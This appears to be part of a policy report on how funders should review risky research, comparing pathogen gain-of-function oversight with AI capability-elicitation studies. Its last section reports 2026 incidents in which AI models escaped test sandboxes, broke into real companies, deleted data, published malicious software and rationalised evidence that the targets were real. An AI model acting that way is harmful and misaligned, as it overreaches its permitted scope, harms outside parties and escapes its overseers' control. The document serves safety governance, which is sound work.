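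GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) found that the policy was unclear about how HHS reviewed and approved proposals. It recommended that HHS share non-sensitive information about who takes part in reviews, what expertise they have and how they apply the criteria. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed. By December 2025, it had not carried out this recommendation or the one calling for a written referral standard, although HHS and other departments had carried out 49 of GAO's 58 recommendations on pathogen research from the past decade.

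In January 2026 GAO went further, recommending that HHS publish and regularly update the outcomes of risk reviews, the steps taken to reduce risk and the total number of higher-risk pathogen projects it supports. Agencies already collect much of this information. In December 2024 they sent the White House a report on the risks they had found in DURC projects and the precautions for each. FDA officials said they did not publish such information because nobody required them to, while officials at ASPR and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention supported sharing some of it. HHS again took no position on the recommendation but promised openness once it had a replacement policy in place, which came in July.

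Transparency has improved somewhat. ASPR's page gives the outcome of each P3CO review. Since June 2025, institutions with NIH money for genetic engineering research have had to post the minutes of their biosafety committees, and NIH posts the members' names. But these are local committees, so their minutes do not show who at HHS judged the most dangerous proposals. The new review body will have to report each year, name its members and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, but the U.S. Government does not specify who will receive the names. Sending them only to the White House would not give the public what GAO asked for in 2023.

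### Three designs for a separate reviewer

The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025) would take the decision away from the funding agencies and give it to a new independent agency, the Life Sciences Research Security Board. The board would have nine members: an executive director who is a distinguished life scientist, five other life scientists, two national security experts and a biosafety expert. The President would appoint them, and nobody who had been a federal employee in the previous three years could serve.

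Agencies could not fund high-risk research unless a majority of the board approved it. The board would also settle disputes about which research counts as high-risk. Agencies would have to notify the board at least 30 days before making any life sciences award, and the board could call in a proposal for review even if the agency had cleared it. This addresses the referral problem, because the board would not depend on an agency's judgement about what to send.

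The bill's conflict rules are practical because they don't automatically exclude the scientists who know the work best. Board members must disclose any past or present work on high-risk research, which counts as a potential conflict. If the government's ethics office finds a real conflict, the board has to manage it, for example by having the member sit out the decision.

The bill would require the board to publish an annual report on its findings and decisions, including the separate views of any member who wants to add them, with classified material in an annex. But the first report is due 360 days after the board sets up an advisory panel of scientists, and the bill doesn't require the board to set one up, so a report might never come due.

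A Senate committee approved the bill by 11 votes to 2 (Office of Senator Rand Paul, *Rand Paul’s Bipartisan Risky Research Review Act Approved*) and sent it to the full Senate in September 2025. There is no sign of a vote since then. If the bill does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Snyder and colleagues propose a larger agency that would intervene less. It would report to the President and cover all research in the United States, including privately funded work. Its own panel would review the research most likely to produce a pandemic pathogen. Research institutions would usually review other dual-use work themselves and send the agency their results, and it would overrule them only in extreme circumstances. The agency would publish as much of its reasoning as privacy and security allow. People who disagreed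 with a decision could appeal to a board that includes outside experts, an option none of the other designs offers.

They argue that strong oversight need not hold back science, pointing to Switzerland, Canada and the United Kingdom, which have more unified systems and are at least as productive as the United States in life sciences research. They also acknowledge that there is little evidence on whether many existing safety requirements work. The comparison between countries is reassuring but weak evidence, because the countries differ in many other ways.

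The government has chosen a more modest arrangement: it will run the review body through a federally funded research and development center, which ASPR says will preserve the body's independence. This should put some distance between the reviewers and NIH's programme staff. But the members will include government officials, and the center will depend on a government contract. Agencies will still do the first sorting and make the final funding decision, although the body will receive the scientists' own statements about borderline proposals and can audit a sample of the negative ones. The body's independence will depend largely on which agency holds the contract and whether the center can publish a finding that the agency dislikes.

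### Objections about delay and politics

A slow review can do harm too. Peters (2024), the senator who later cosponsored the bill, warned that other countries could make crucial discoveries while red tape slowed American researchers. He also worried that private donors could keep funding the work without proper safeguards. ASM, the microbiologists' society, said in a statement quoted by CIDRAP News that shutting down the kinds of research the 2026 policy defines would leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks.

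These critics can cite the bill's 30-day notice, which would apply to every federal life sciences award, including studies of how seeds germinate. The board could hire no more than 25 staff, who could not read most of the notices carefully. Agencies could use the month to finish their paperwork, so the real delay might be small, but the board would need a quick way to pick out the few proposals that need careful review.

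In emergencies, the bill usefully lets the agency fund the research temporarily if the board has not decided within 15 days of a request for expedited review. The 2026 policy gives its review body 30 days for such reviews but has no provision for a missed deadline.

Reviewers who are independent of the funder can still face political pressure. In 2025 NIH's leadership, acting on a presidential order, overruled staff who had judged some of the suspended projects safe. The bill would protect board members by letting the President remove them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. Snyder and colleagues expect independence to reduce undue political influence, yet the authority they propose would report directly to the President. Under the 2026 policy, the President's office has the final say on every agency's plan for carrying it out. Some political control is legitimate, since voters can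 remove politicians but not a review panel. But officials could use a risk review to stop research they dislike for other reasons.

Foundations face a similar problem, because a founder or large donor may be enthusiastic about a project or friendly with the company involved. Inglesby and Lipsitch suggest that the head of a private funder should approve such research only if the review committee has endorsed it. The head could still turn down a project that the committee had endorsed.

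### Finding reviewers for an AI proposal

Few people have elicited dangerous capabilities from AI models, and many of them work for developers, used to, or hope to. Others rely on grants from the same few foundations. Developers helped pay for the AI Safety Fund, and *Model evaluation for extreme risks* had several authors who worked for developers. A funder that excluded everyone with a tie to the field might have a panel that could not tell an ordinary test from a dangerous one.

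Inglesby and Lipsitch propose a workable compromise for biology, in which most reviewers are free of institutional conflicts, such as employment by the funding agency. An AI funder could adopt the same rule and fill the independent seats from neighbouring fields. A bank's network security specialist understands break-ins without having tested a language model, and a hospital trial specialist knows what can go wrong with human participants. For the remaining seats, the funder could follow the Senate bill and require members to disclose their interests and sit out decisions that affect those interests. These should include shares in a developer, consulting fees and pending grant applications, as well as salaries.

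The company in the previous section wants to train a model to be as good as possible at breaking into computer networks, and the funder has five possible reviewers. Three are a bank's security chief, a university cryptographer and a retired government investigator, none of whom has any tie to the company. The fourth is a former employee who knows the company's training system better than the others but still holds its shares, so the funder asks her to answer the panel's questions in writing without giving her a vote. The last is an expert on protecting model weights who works for a competitor. He might gain from a refusal or from reading the plans, so the funder finds someone else. Funders checking for conflicts tend to look for people who want a project to go ahead, and can easily forget those who would benefit from stopping it.

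When the applicant is a developer, its own staff know the model best and may have the strongest security. They also have an interest in the result, since an alarming one could delay a product. The funder should take their account of the facts seriously but have somebody else make the judgement. The 2026 policy requires institutions to assemble five experts with no stake in the project, which a small nonprofit with twelve people in one office can't do. Several funders could instead pay for a shared panel, which would also review enough cases to become consistent.

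Secrecy is often justified, because a proposal may describe a weakness in a model that millions of people are using. But if reviewers sign a confidentiality agreement with the developer, its lawyers may be able to stop them from raising a concern. It is safer for them to sign with the funder, on terms that let them report a serious danger to the funder's board or the authorities and say publicly, without giving technical details, that they disagreed with a decision.

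### Models that come out before the review ends

Ninety days is a long time to review a proposal for AI research. The AI Safety Fund's 2024 grants lasted a year or less, so a 90-day review would last at least a quarter as long as the project. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, six months of improvements in elicitation were enough to justify a new assessment of a model. A 90-day review takes about half that time, so the methods in the proposal may be out of date before the work begins.

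Tests of unreleased models are harder still. Suppose a developer offers a nonprofit access to its next model six weeks before release, for a trial of whether the model helps novices with laboratory work. If the funder starts a 90-day review that day, it will decide nearly seven weeks after the model is public. The nonprofit could still run the trial then, but too late to influence the release. Approving everything quickly would be no better, because the trial uses a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests.

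The funder can do most of the review before anyone offers a model. In this case, the panel could assess the trial's design months earlier, including the tasks, the rules for participants and computer security, and approve it for a year. When the new model arrived, two panel members would check within five working days whether anything important had changed. The approval would lapse if the model was much more capable than those the panel had in mind, or if the developer wanted the nonprofit to hold a copy of the weights. The full panel would then have to meet, even if that meant missing the release.

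A funder also needs to decide what happens when reviewers miss their deadline. The bill's 15-day rule makes sense in a public health emergency, when people may die during a delay. For elicitation research, silence should not count as approval if the project would create a model or dataset that someone could steal, since nobody can reliably recover every copy. If the project only repeats an approved test on a similar model with its safeguards on, the funder could reasonably let it start once the deadline passes.

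### What a funder can disclose

Officials at ASPR and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention told GAO that agencies could publish how many pathogen proposals they review and how many they turn down because of risk. An AI funder could do the same without giving anything away, and could go further. Each year it could publish:

- its screening questions and review criteria;
- the panel members' names, employers and declared interests;
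- the number of proposals it screened, reviewed, approved, changed and refused, and how long the reviews took;
- the kinds of change it asked for, such as a proxy task or tighter control of access;
- how often reviewers disagreed, with their reasons in general terms;
- the name of the person who signed each approval.

The funder should not publish the threat models in the applications, any technique for getting past a model's safeguards, the details of a project's security or the location of hazardous files. Some less obvious facts are sensitive too. For example, if a funder announces that it refused a proposal because the method would probably have worked on a particular model, readers learn that the method is worth trying.

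If a foundation reports that it reviewed three proposals in a year and refused one, people in the field may guess whose it was and what it involved. Combining several years' figures would make that harder. If reviewers have received threats, as NIH staff did, the funder could publish their fields and declared interests without their names. An outside auditor bound by the same secrecy agreement could then read the names and a sample of the full decisions once a year, and publish an opinion on whether the funder had followed its own rules.

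## Weighing risk against benefit and asking for a safer design

Risk estimates can be too uncertain for a reviewer to weigh numerically against a project's benefits. When scientists estimated the risk of the ferret experiments, their results differed by a factor of about 40 million.

### The dispute over laboratory pandemics

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, considered a laboratory that works for one year on a deadly influenza virus that spreads easily. They used the insurers' definition of risk, probability times consequence:

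*expected deaths = chance that a worker is infected × chance that the infection spreads worldwide × deaths in the resulting pandemic*

For the first factor, they used US reports on select agents, which recorded four infections over 2,044 laboratory-years at biosafety level 3 (the second-highest level), or about 0.2 per cent a year per laboratory. In simple models, the chance that one infection would spread worldwide is between 5 and 60 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a chance of about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 that such a laboratory starts a pandemic in a given year.

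They then assumed that 24 to 38 per cent of the world's 7 billion people would catch the virus, as in past influenza pandemics, and that it would kill between 1 and 60 per cent of them. This gave 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. (They print 2 million as the death toll of the mildest pandemic, but their inputs give about 17 million, which is also the figure needed to get 2,000 expected deaths.) These estimates average the great majority of years, when nobody would die, with very rare years when millions would.

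Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam had carried out one of the two ferret studies. Replying in January 2015, Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, objected that national averages ignored the precautions in his laboratory. He started from the same reports, but noted that none of the infections involved a virus. He then reduced the risk one precaution at a time:

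| Reason for the reduction | Size of the reduction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No viral infections in 70,000 worker-years | Starting point | Under 1 infection in 70,000 worker-years |
| Airtight cabinets, protective equipment, training, working in pairs | 10 times | Under 1 in 700,000 |
| Vaccination of staff | About 3 times | Under 1 in 2 million |
| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 times | Under 1 in 10 million |
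| Vaccinated and treated workers shed less virus | 100 times | An infection spreads in at most 0.6% of cases, down from 60% |
| Quarantine | 100 times | At most 0.006% |
| The virus is adapted to ferrets | 2 times | At most 0.003% |

With ten people working in the facility, he expected an infection that spread to someone else less than once in 33 billion years.

Different readings of the accident reports account for only a factor of about 14 in the gap between the two sides. The rest, a factor of nearly 3 million, comes from Fouchier's assumptions about the precautions and the virus. Lipsitch and Inglesby called the factor of 10 arbitrary in their 2015 *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*. They thought vaccines and drugs would make an infected worker perhaps five to eight times less infectious, and only if the laboratory noticed the infection and the drugs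 worked on the altered virus. They also pointed out that many workers in the accident reports had already had vaccines and prompt treatment, so Fouchier was counting some of the protection twice.

They also dispute his starting point. Even if no accident has happened in a given number of laboratory-years, the true rate could plausibly be as high as three divided by that number. For 2,044 laboratory-years, this is about 0.15 per cent, not much below their original 0.2 per cent.

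A more general problem is that Fouchier multiplied the effects of the precautions together as if they would fail independently. But if nobody notices an infection, the worker gets neither drugs nor quarantine. If that happened in only one infection in 20, and those infections spread as easily as they would without any precautions, the chance of onward spread would be about 500 times his figure. Accidents can also happen outside the well-equipped laboratory. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff sent out dangerous material that they believed was harmless or uncontaminated.

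Fouchier was right that a review should look at the actual laboratory, and Lipsitch and Inglesby had said that their figures might be too high for the best-equipped ones. But his estimate of once in 33 billion years is hard to believe, because the chance that one of its seven steps is badly wrong is so much larger. When an applicant to an AI funder multiplies the failure probabilities of several safeguards to get a tiny risk, reviewers should look for a single event that would defeat several of them at once. For example, a dishonest system administrator might get past the access controls, the monitoring and the encryption.

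### Why Gryphon Scientific compared risks instead

During the funding pause, NIH hired the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to study the question independently. Its report, *Assessing the Risks and Benefits of Conducting Research on Pathogens* (2016), covered accidents, deliberate acts against a laboratory, misuse of published information, and benefits. For accidents, the firm used much the same formula as Lipsitch and Inglesby.

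The firm was asked for the absolute risk of an accident but could not supply it. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk*, explain that human error dominated the risk, but that they found only one source that had measured errors in biological laboratories. They had to borrow error rates from other industries, mainly aerospace and nuclear power. The United States had no comprehensive record of laboratory accidents, and the number of its high-containment laboratories was unknown.

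The firm compared modified viruses with natural ones. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) reports that a modified influenza virus would pose a greater pandemic risk than any known natural strain if it spread as well as a pandemic strain and killed at least 5 per cent of the people it infected. Every other combination of traits would be less dangerous than the natural 1918 virus. For bird flu, the only change that increased the risk was better transmission, which was the subject of the ferret studies.

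He also concluded that security deserved as much attention as safety. A thief who secretly infected a member of the public would be much more likely to start an outbreak than an infected worker, whose health the laboratory monitors. One such deliberate infection every 50 to 200 years would pose as much risk as accidents.

The draft report did contain one rough absolute figure. It estimated that 100 influenza laboratories might together cause a pandemic once every 750 to 5,000 years if three infections had gone unreported in 20 years, as quoted in Klotz (2015), *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*. The firm knew of no infections in those laboratories, so three was a guess. Klotz, a critic of the research, used the firm's numbers for a laboratory working on transmissible bird flu to calculate a 1 in 5.6 million chance of a pandemic each year. That is hundreds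 or thousands of times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate, but with 90 million deaths in a pandemic, it still came to 16.4 expected deaths per laboratory-year. Klotz remarks that no ethics board would approve a study of human subjects with that many expected deaths.

AI funders have even less data, because nobody has compiled a record of stolen models or leaked test sets equivalent to those 2,044 laboratory-years. They can still compare designs, since a security specialist who cannot estimate the probability of a theft can often say which of two designs would expose less to a thief.

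### What counts as a benefit

Experts disagree just as much about the benefits. For its 2026 review, GAO interviewed eight experts. Four thought that gain-of-function research of concern had helped produce vaccines and therapeutics for specific viruses, such as the one that causes COVID-19, and four disagreed. One supporter said that scientists had used such research to grow that virus quickly in cell culture and test whether a vaccine worked. One sceptic said that companies develop vaccines against threats found in nature, and that nobody knows whether a strain made in a laboratory will ever appear there.

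Seven of the eight agreed that the research had advanced scientific knowledge, although one considered the advances only incremental. GAO chose people with a range of views, so an even split among eight of them does not show how opinion divides in the field. Its written evidence was also limited, since seven of the 11 publications from its literature search were commentaries and only two were research articles.

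Part of the disagreement is about what it means for research to lead to a vaccine. Some of GAO's sources count a study if it adds to knowledge that vaccine developers later use, which almost any competent basic research does. Others count it only if developers used that study directly, and very little basic research meets that standard.

Even when officials use a result, it may not improve their decisions. Lipsitch and Inglesby mention in their reply to Fouchier that US health officials sent teams to Cambodia after finding mutations there that the ferret studies had identified. But nobody knows whether those strains were more dangerous than others. The virus behind the 2009 pandemic lacked one of the best-known warning mutations, so officials who relied on that mutation might have focused on other viruses.

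The critics also noticed that Fouchier's defence weakened his case for the benefits. If viruses adapted to ferrets usually do badly in people, the experiments are safer but predict less about human pandemics. If only one in four such strains were dangerous in people, as in Lipsitch and Inglesby's example, the risk would fall to a quarter, but three out of four warnings based on the experiments would be false. AI proposals can have the same problem when an applicant describes a test as realistic in discussing its value and artificial in discussing its risk.

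In their 2014 article, Lipsitch and Inglesby propose measuring benefits by opportunity cost, which means comparing a dangerous experiment with the best safer use of the same money, as the later NTI guidance also does. They therefore don't count possible unexpected discoveries in the dangerous experiment's favor, since the safer work might produce them too. *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) draws a similar principle from the Nuremberg Code, that researchers should put lives at risk only for benefits that safer means cannot achieve. The code concerns experiments on human subjects, but according to the ethical analysis *Gain-of-Function Research*, Lipsitch and his co-authors argue that its reasoning also applies to other risky research.

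Some dangerous work passes this test. Casagrande concluded that certain gain-of-function methods were critical for developing animals in which coronaviruses cause human-like disease. Researchers need these animals for advanced work on vaccines and drugs. For other purposes, he found that alternatives existed. A reviewer should therefore assess each experiment separately, even within one grant.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

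A modified pathogen may be completely new, and one infected person can spread it without meaning to. A language model does not normally spread by itself, and somebody usually has to choose to misuse it. Eliciting a dangerous capability also does not necessarily create one. If a team questions a public chatbot and finds that it can provide more information than expected, any user could already have obtained the same answers. The project has added the knowledge that the capability exists, and perhaps a good way to elicit it.

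Shevlane and colleagues' comparison with gain-of-function research fits training better, because training may produce a model that can do things no model could do before. Training is worse than gain-of-function research in one respect, because a thief can copy a model file perfectly and doesn't need a laboratory to maintain it.

How much a project adds to the danger depends on who already has the model. So does what anybody can still do about the result:

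| Who has the model | What elicitation may add to the danger | What the result can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, because the weights are public | Little from removing refusals; more from long and expensive training | Defences, and decisions about later models |
| Users of the developer's service | A way past the safeguards, or a trained copy without them | The developer can fix the safeguards or restrict the service |
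| Only the developer | A dangerous model that outsiders could not otherwise obtain | Whether and how to release the model at all |

The last row has both the largest possible benefit and the largest possible loss. A developer cannot take back the weights once it has published them, so a test after publication is worth much less to the developer.

The risk a project adds also depends on when others publish or discover the same thing. In Gryphon Scientific's analysis, Casagrande treated the risk from publishing a method as already realised if somebody had published it before. By that standard, little information risk remained for influenza. An AI applicant can similarly argue that if another group will find the same ability within three months, the project brings the danger forward by only three months.

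Reviewers should accept this argument when there is evidence for it, such as a rival model that already comes close. But an early discovery also brings the benefits forward by only three months, so an applicant cannot use the argument to discount the risk and then claim the full value of the warning. The argument also fails when every group uses it, because five groups could each go ahead on the grounds that one of the other four was bound to, even though none would have done the work if the others had not been considering it.

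In OpenAI's study of its own open-weight model, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared the model with what was already available. But they warn that a series of releases could gradually reach a dangerous level even if each one adds little. A funder with many similar grants should therefore sometimes consider their combined effect.

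### A laboratory trial with a stand-in virus

Two recent studies show what asking for a safer design means in practice. The first, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), tested whether language models help beginners do work like that needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants made particles of a virus that scientists commonly use to carry genes into cells, rather than a dangerous one.

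The trial lasted eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block hazardous exchanges) switched off. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and they had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

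Four of the 77 people with the models completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). The difference was far from statistically significant. The models seemed to help more with individual steps. In growing cells, 68.8 per cent of the model group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed significance. The model group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked.

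The trial does not rule out uplift from the models. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean the model made success less likely, to 2.62. The estimate applies only to the models of mid-2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. The researchers advise against using it as a worst-case figure.

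A computer-based test would have been cheaper and safer than a laboratory study, but it might have given a very different impression. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The two studies used different tasks, so their results do not contradict each other, but anyone who saw only the computer results could easily have expected a large effect in the laboratory. The laboratory work required hands-on skills, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

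The laboratory trial was safer than a realistic attempt in other ways. Participants did the steps as separate tasks and never joined them into one project. The researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, and simplified one of the hardest tasks. These choices probably made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker. But a real attacker could work for longer than eight weeks and ask other people for help, so simply adjusting the result up or down would not give the true risk.

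### OpenAI's worst-case training

OpenAI was preparing to publish the weights of gpt-oss, so Wallace and colleagues first tried to do what an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing might do with them.

The researchers first trained the model until it almost never refused a harmful request. They then made two specialised versions. They trained one on biology questions and taught it to use a web browser better, and trained the other on 264 capture-the-flag exercises in cybersecurity. They tested both versions mostly on harmless proxies for the difficult steps of an attack, and did not release either one.

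The biology version improved substantially. It was generally the most capable open-weight model in the comparison, although often by a small margin. On most tests it scored below OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be under its "High" risk threshold, and it still did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. The cybersecurity version improved so slightly on professional-level exercises that the gain could have been chance. None of the models completed the simulated networks without hints. OpenAI decided to publish gpt-oss partly because of these results.

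The study may have understated the worst case, because its training data were limited and its agent software was simple. But its comparison with other open-weight models probably overstated gpt-oss's lead, because those models did not get the same training.

Testing only the version OpenAI planned to release would have been safer, but not enough to learn the same thing. That version scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, whereas after training the model scored above the experts.

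But the researchers attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing the refusals and to the browsing tool. A reviewer could have asked them to pause after those two steps and check the scores before adding specialised practice. The case for continuing would have been strong if the model was close to the threshold, but if it was still far below, the practice might not have been worth the risk. The team could reasonably reply that nobody knew beforehand how little the practice would add, and that a determined attacker would not have stopped early.

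### What to ask of a safer alternative

An applicant should explain what each safer version would fail to reveal. A proxy task can leave out the difficulty of combining several steps or obtaining materials. It can also exaggerate the danger if the real task needs a skill that the proxy does not. Weaker elicitation can miss an ability because the model refuses or has poor tools. Testing a smaller model may miss an ability that appears only in the larger one. Replacing human participants with a computer test saves time and avoids teaching people hazardous skills, but it leaves out the mistakes people make when they follow a model's advice.

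The applicant should name a decision that the more dangerous version could change and the safer one could not. Showing that the safer version is less realistic isn't enough, since that is nearly always true. If a developer will release its model regardless of the test results, extra realism will not improve that decision.

A team can often run the harmless version first and run the dangerous one only if the first result doesn't settle the decision. A high score on a fair proxy may be enough to justify stronger safeguards, while a low score is harder to interpret, for the reasons above, and may justify a closer look.

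### A worked example

Suppose a developer is about to decide whether to publish a model's weights. A nonprofit asks a funder for $500,000 to train a copy of the model to be as good as possible at attacking computer networks, and will give the developer the results before the decision. The figures here are invented to show the method.

The main danger is that someone steals the trained copy. The reviewers estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance of theft and, if that happens, a 1 in 20 chance that the thief causes a major attack that would not otherwise have happened. The risk of theft therefore adds a 1 in 20,000 chance of a major attack. If such an attack costs society $10 billion, the expected harm is $500,000.

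The benefit is a better release decision. The reviewers estimate:

- a 5 per cent chance that the model is dangerous enough for publication to matter;
- a 40 per cent chance that the study reveals this when ordinary tests would have missed it;
- a 50 per cent chance that the developer then keeps the weights private;
- a 2 per cent chance that publishing such a model would have led to a major attack.

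Multiplied together, these give a 1 in 5,000 chance of preventing a $10 billion attack, an expected benefit of $2 million. The reviewers also allow a 1 per cent chance that a false alarm from the study leads the developer to hold back a safe model worth $50 million to the public, an expected loss of $500,000. Subtracting this and the $500,000 grant, which stands for whatever else the money could have done, leaves a net benefit of $1 million.

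The benefit is twice the expected harm, so the project passes. It would break even at an added probability of 1 in 10,000, because that chance of a $10 billion attack has an expected cost of $1 million, which equals the benefit. If the thief's chance of success stays the same, this corresponds to a 1 in 500 chance of theft. The reviewers can therefore ask a security specialist whether the nonprofit's chance of losing the file is clearly lower than 1 in 500.

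The nonprofit could also offer a safer version, in which it removes the model's refusals but gives it no practice at attacking networks. This costs $300,000. It has only a 30 per cent chance of revealing a danger that ordinary tests would miss, but a stolen copy is ten times less likely to lead to a major attack. The table shows how the answer changes with the design and the assumptions:

| Version or assumption | Net benefit | Expected harm | Balance |
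|---|---|---|---|
| Original proposal | $1.00m | $0.50m | +$0.50m |
| Chance of theft is 1 in 100 | $1.00m | $5.00m | −$4.00m |
| Chance of theft is 1 in 10,000 | $1.00m | $0.05m | +$0.95m |
| Developer acts on a warning 10% of the time, and on false alarms correspondingly less | −$0.20m | $0.50m | −$0.70m |
| A similar model will soon be public, which cuts the attacks prevented and caused by three quarters | −$0.50m | $0.13m | −$0.63m |
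| Safer version | $0.70m | $0.05m | +$0.65m |
| Safer version, chance of theft is 1 in 100 | $0.70m | $0.50m | +$0.20m |

If the specialist can say only that the chance of a theft is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, reviewers can't use the calculation to decide whether to fund the original proposal. The result could be anywhere from a loss of $4 million to a gain of nearly $1 million, and arguing longer about the probability is unlikely to help. But the safer version comes out ahead across that whole range. It also beats the original on the reviewers' first estimates. The original passed on those estimates, so reviewers who asked only whether the benefits exceeded the risks would have approved the worse project.

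The developer's willingness to act on warnings matters as much as security. If the developer would act on only one warning in ten, the study is not worth the money even if theft is impossible. Before spending weeks estimating the probability of theft, the funder could ask the developer what result would make it keep the weights private.

The assumed cost of a major attack doesn't affect whether the benefit exceeds the harm, as long as the attacks prevented and the attacks caused are equally bad. If an attack cost $100 billion instead of $10 billion, the expected benefit and the expected harm would both be ten times as large, and the balance would rise to $14 million in the project's favour. But a thief with a specially trained model might do more damage than someone using the ordinary published one. If the thief's attack cost $40 billion and other attacks still cost $10 billion, the expected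 harm would be $2 million and the original proposal would fail.

Averages also don't show how bad the worst outcome could be. A one in a million chance of killing ten million people counts as ten expected deaths, the same as a near-certain accident that kills ten. A funder may reasonably refuse to treat these risks alike, especially when the people at risk have no say in the decision. It could reject any project whose chance of causing mass casualties exceeds a fixed limit, whatever the expected benefit. Reviewers would still have to estimate that chance, and they would face the same difficulties as Fouchier and his critics.

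## Setting conditions on how the work is done

The risk that someone steals a dangerous model, or that a test harms someone outside the project, depends a good deal on who does the work and where. A funder can lower these risks by putting conditions in the grant agreement, as biosecurity funders have done for years. AI testers learned from a series of accidents in 2026 how much their precautions had left out.

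### What biosecurity funders ask of a laboratory

NTI tells funders to check a laboratory's record, its safety staff and budget, and its security plan. A separate budget line for safety is worth insisting on, because a safety officer paid from general research funds is easily cut when a project runs short of money.

The laboratory also has to suit the hazard. Biologists grade laboratories by biosafety level, from 1 for the least dangerous organisms to 4 for the most dangerous. NTI warns that classifications differ between countries, so a funder should ask what the laboratory's level requires in its country. NTI's examples of good security practice include vetted suppliers and periodic emergency drills, which a funder can check through documents or a visit.

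The U.S. Government also requires checks after the award. Under the 2026 policy, the institution's committee confirms at least once a year that the scientist is following the risk mitigation plan and that the plan still fits the risk. The funding agency must approve any changes to the plan. Scientists must tell the agency if the project's aims, key staff or institutions change, and the institution names one official as its contact for this research. These checks work only if the funder can step in after funding begins, which was the purpose of P3CO's seventh criterion.

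A good stop rule needs both a numerical trigger and a reporting deadline. If a funded project turns into borderline gain-of-function research, the scientist should stop, analyse the risks with the committee and inform the agency, but the policy sets no deadline. If the project may have become the banned kind, the scientist must stop immediately and notify the agency, the committee and the institution's contact within 24 hours. The trigger is a legal definition, so the rule works only if the scientist recognises that the definition might apply. NIH's condition for EcoHealth had a numerical trigger but lacked clear instructions on how quickly to report.

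### Four break-ins during tests of Claude

AI testers normally run a model's actions in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the model's access to other systems, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a sandbox during a test by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. They then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government cyber security agency, the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, and the test was meant to measure their maximum ability to carry out cyberattacks.

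Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. It began on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had found three incidents by the next day, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found a fourth in August. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. Anthropic uses such exercises before releasing a model to find out what it can do and to design safeguards, so the models ran without the usual safeguards against misuse.

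The prompts told the models that they had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, they did have it. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could look for the flag. In its September assessment, Anthropic gives this account of what followed:

- In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into the systems of outside parties after it was unable to abort its task.
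- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It did so in four separate runs, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library, and 15 real systems installed it. The model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it recognised that its target was real.

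Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular noticed any of this while it was happening. The library's security system removed the malicious package after about an hour, but the two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach in July had not detected the intrusions. The January incident went unnoticed for at least six months, and Anthropic missed it in its first search. Staff came across the missing records while collecting material for METR's planned independent investigation. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

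The open connection was the immediate cause, and Anthropic believes that properly isolated tests would have prevented all four incidents. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September it had changed its mind about the models, concluding that they had tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real and had been reckless in pursuing their task. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that the network was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Even the research model's decision to stop may have been luck, because it carried on in most reruns.

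A funder should therefore not accept "the model will know it has gone too far" as a precaution. *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November by the Australian Signals Directorate, a government agency, similarly cautions testers against relying solely on prompts or on safeguards built into the model.

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company admits that it had largely depended on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. A company-wide security drive that spring had missed evaluations, especially third-party ones. The company has since moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger sandboxes and added a live monitor that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person.

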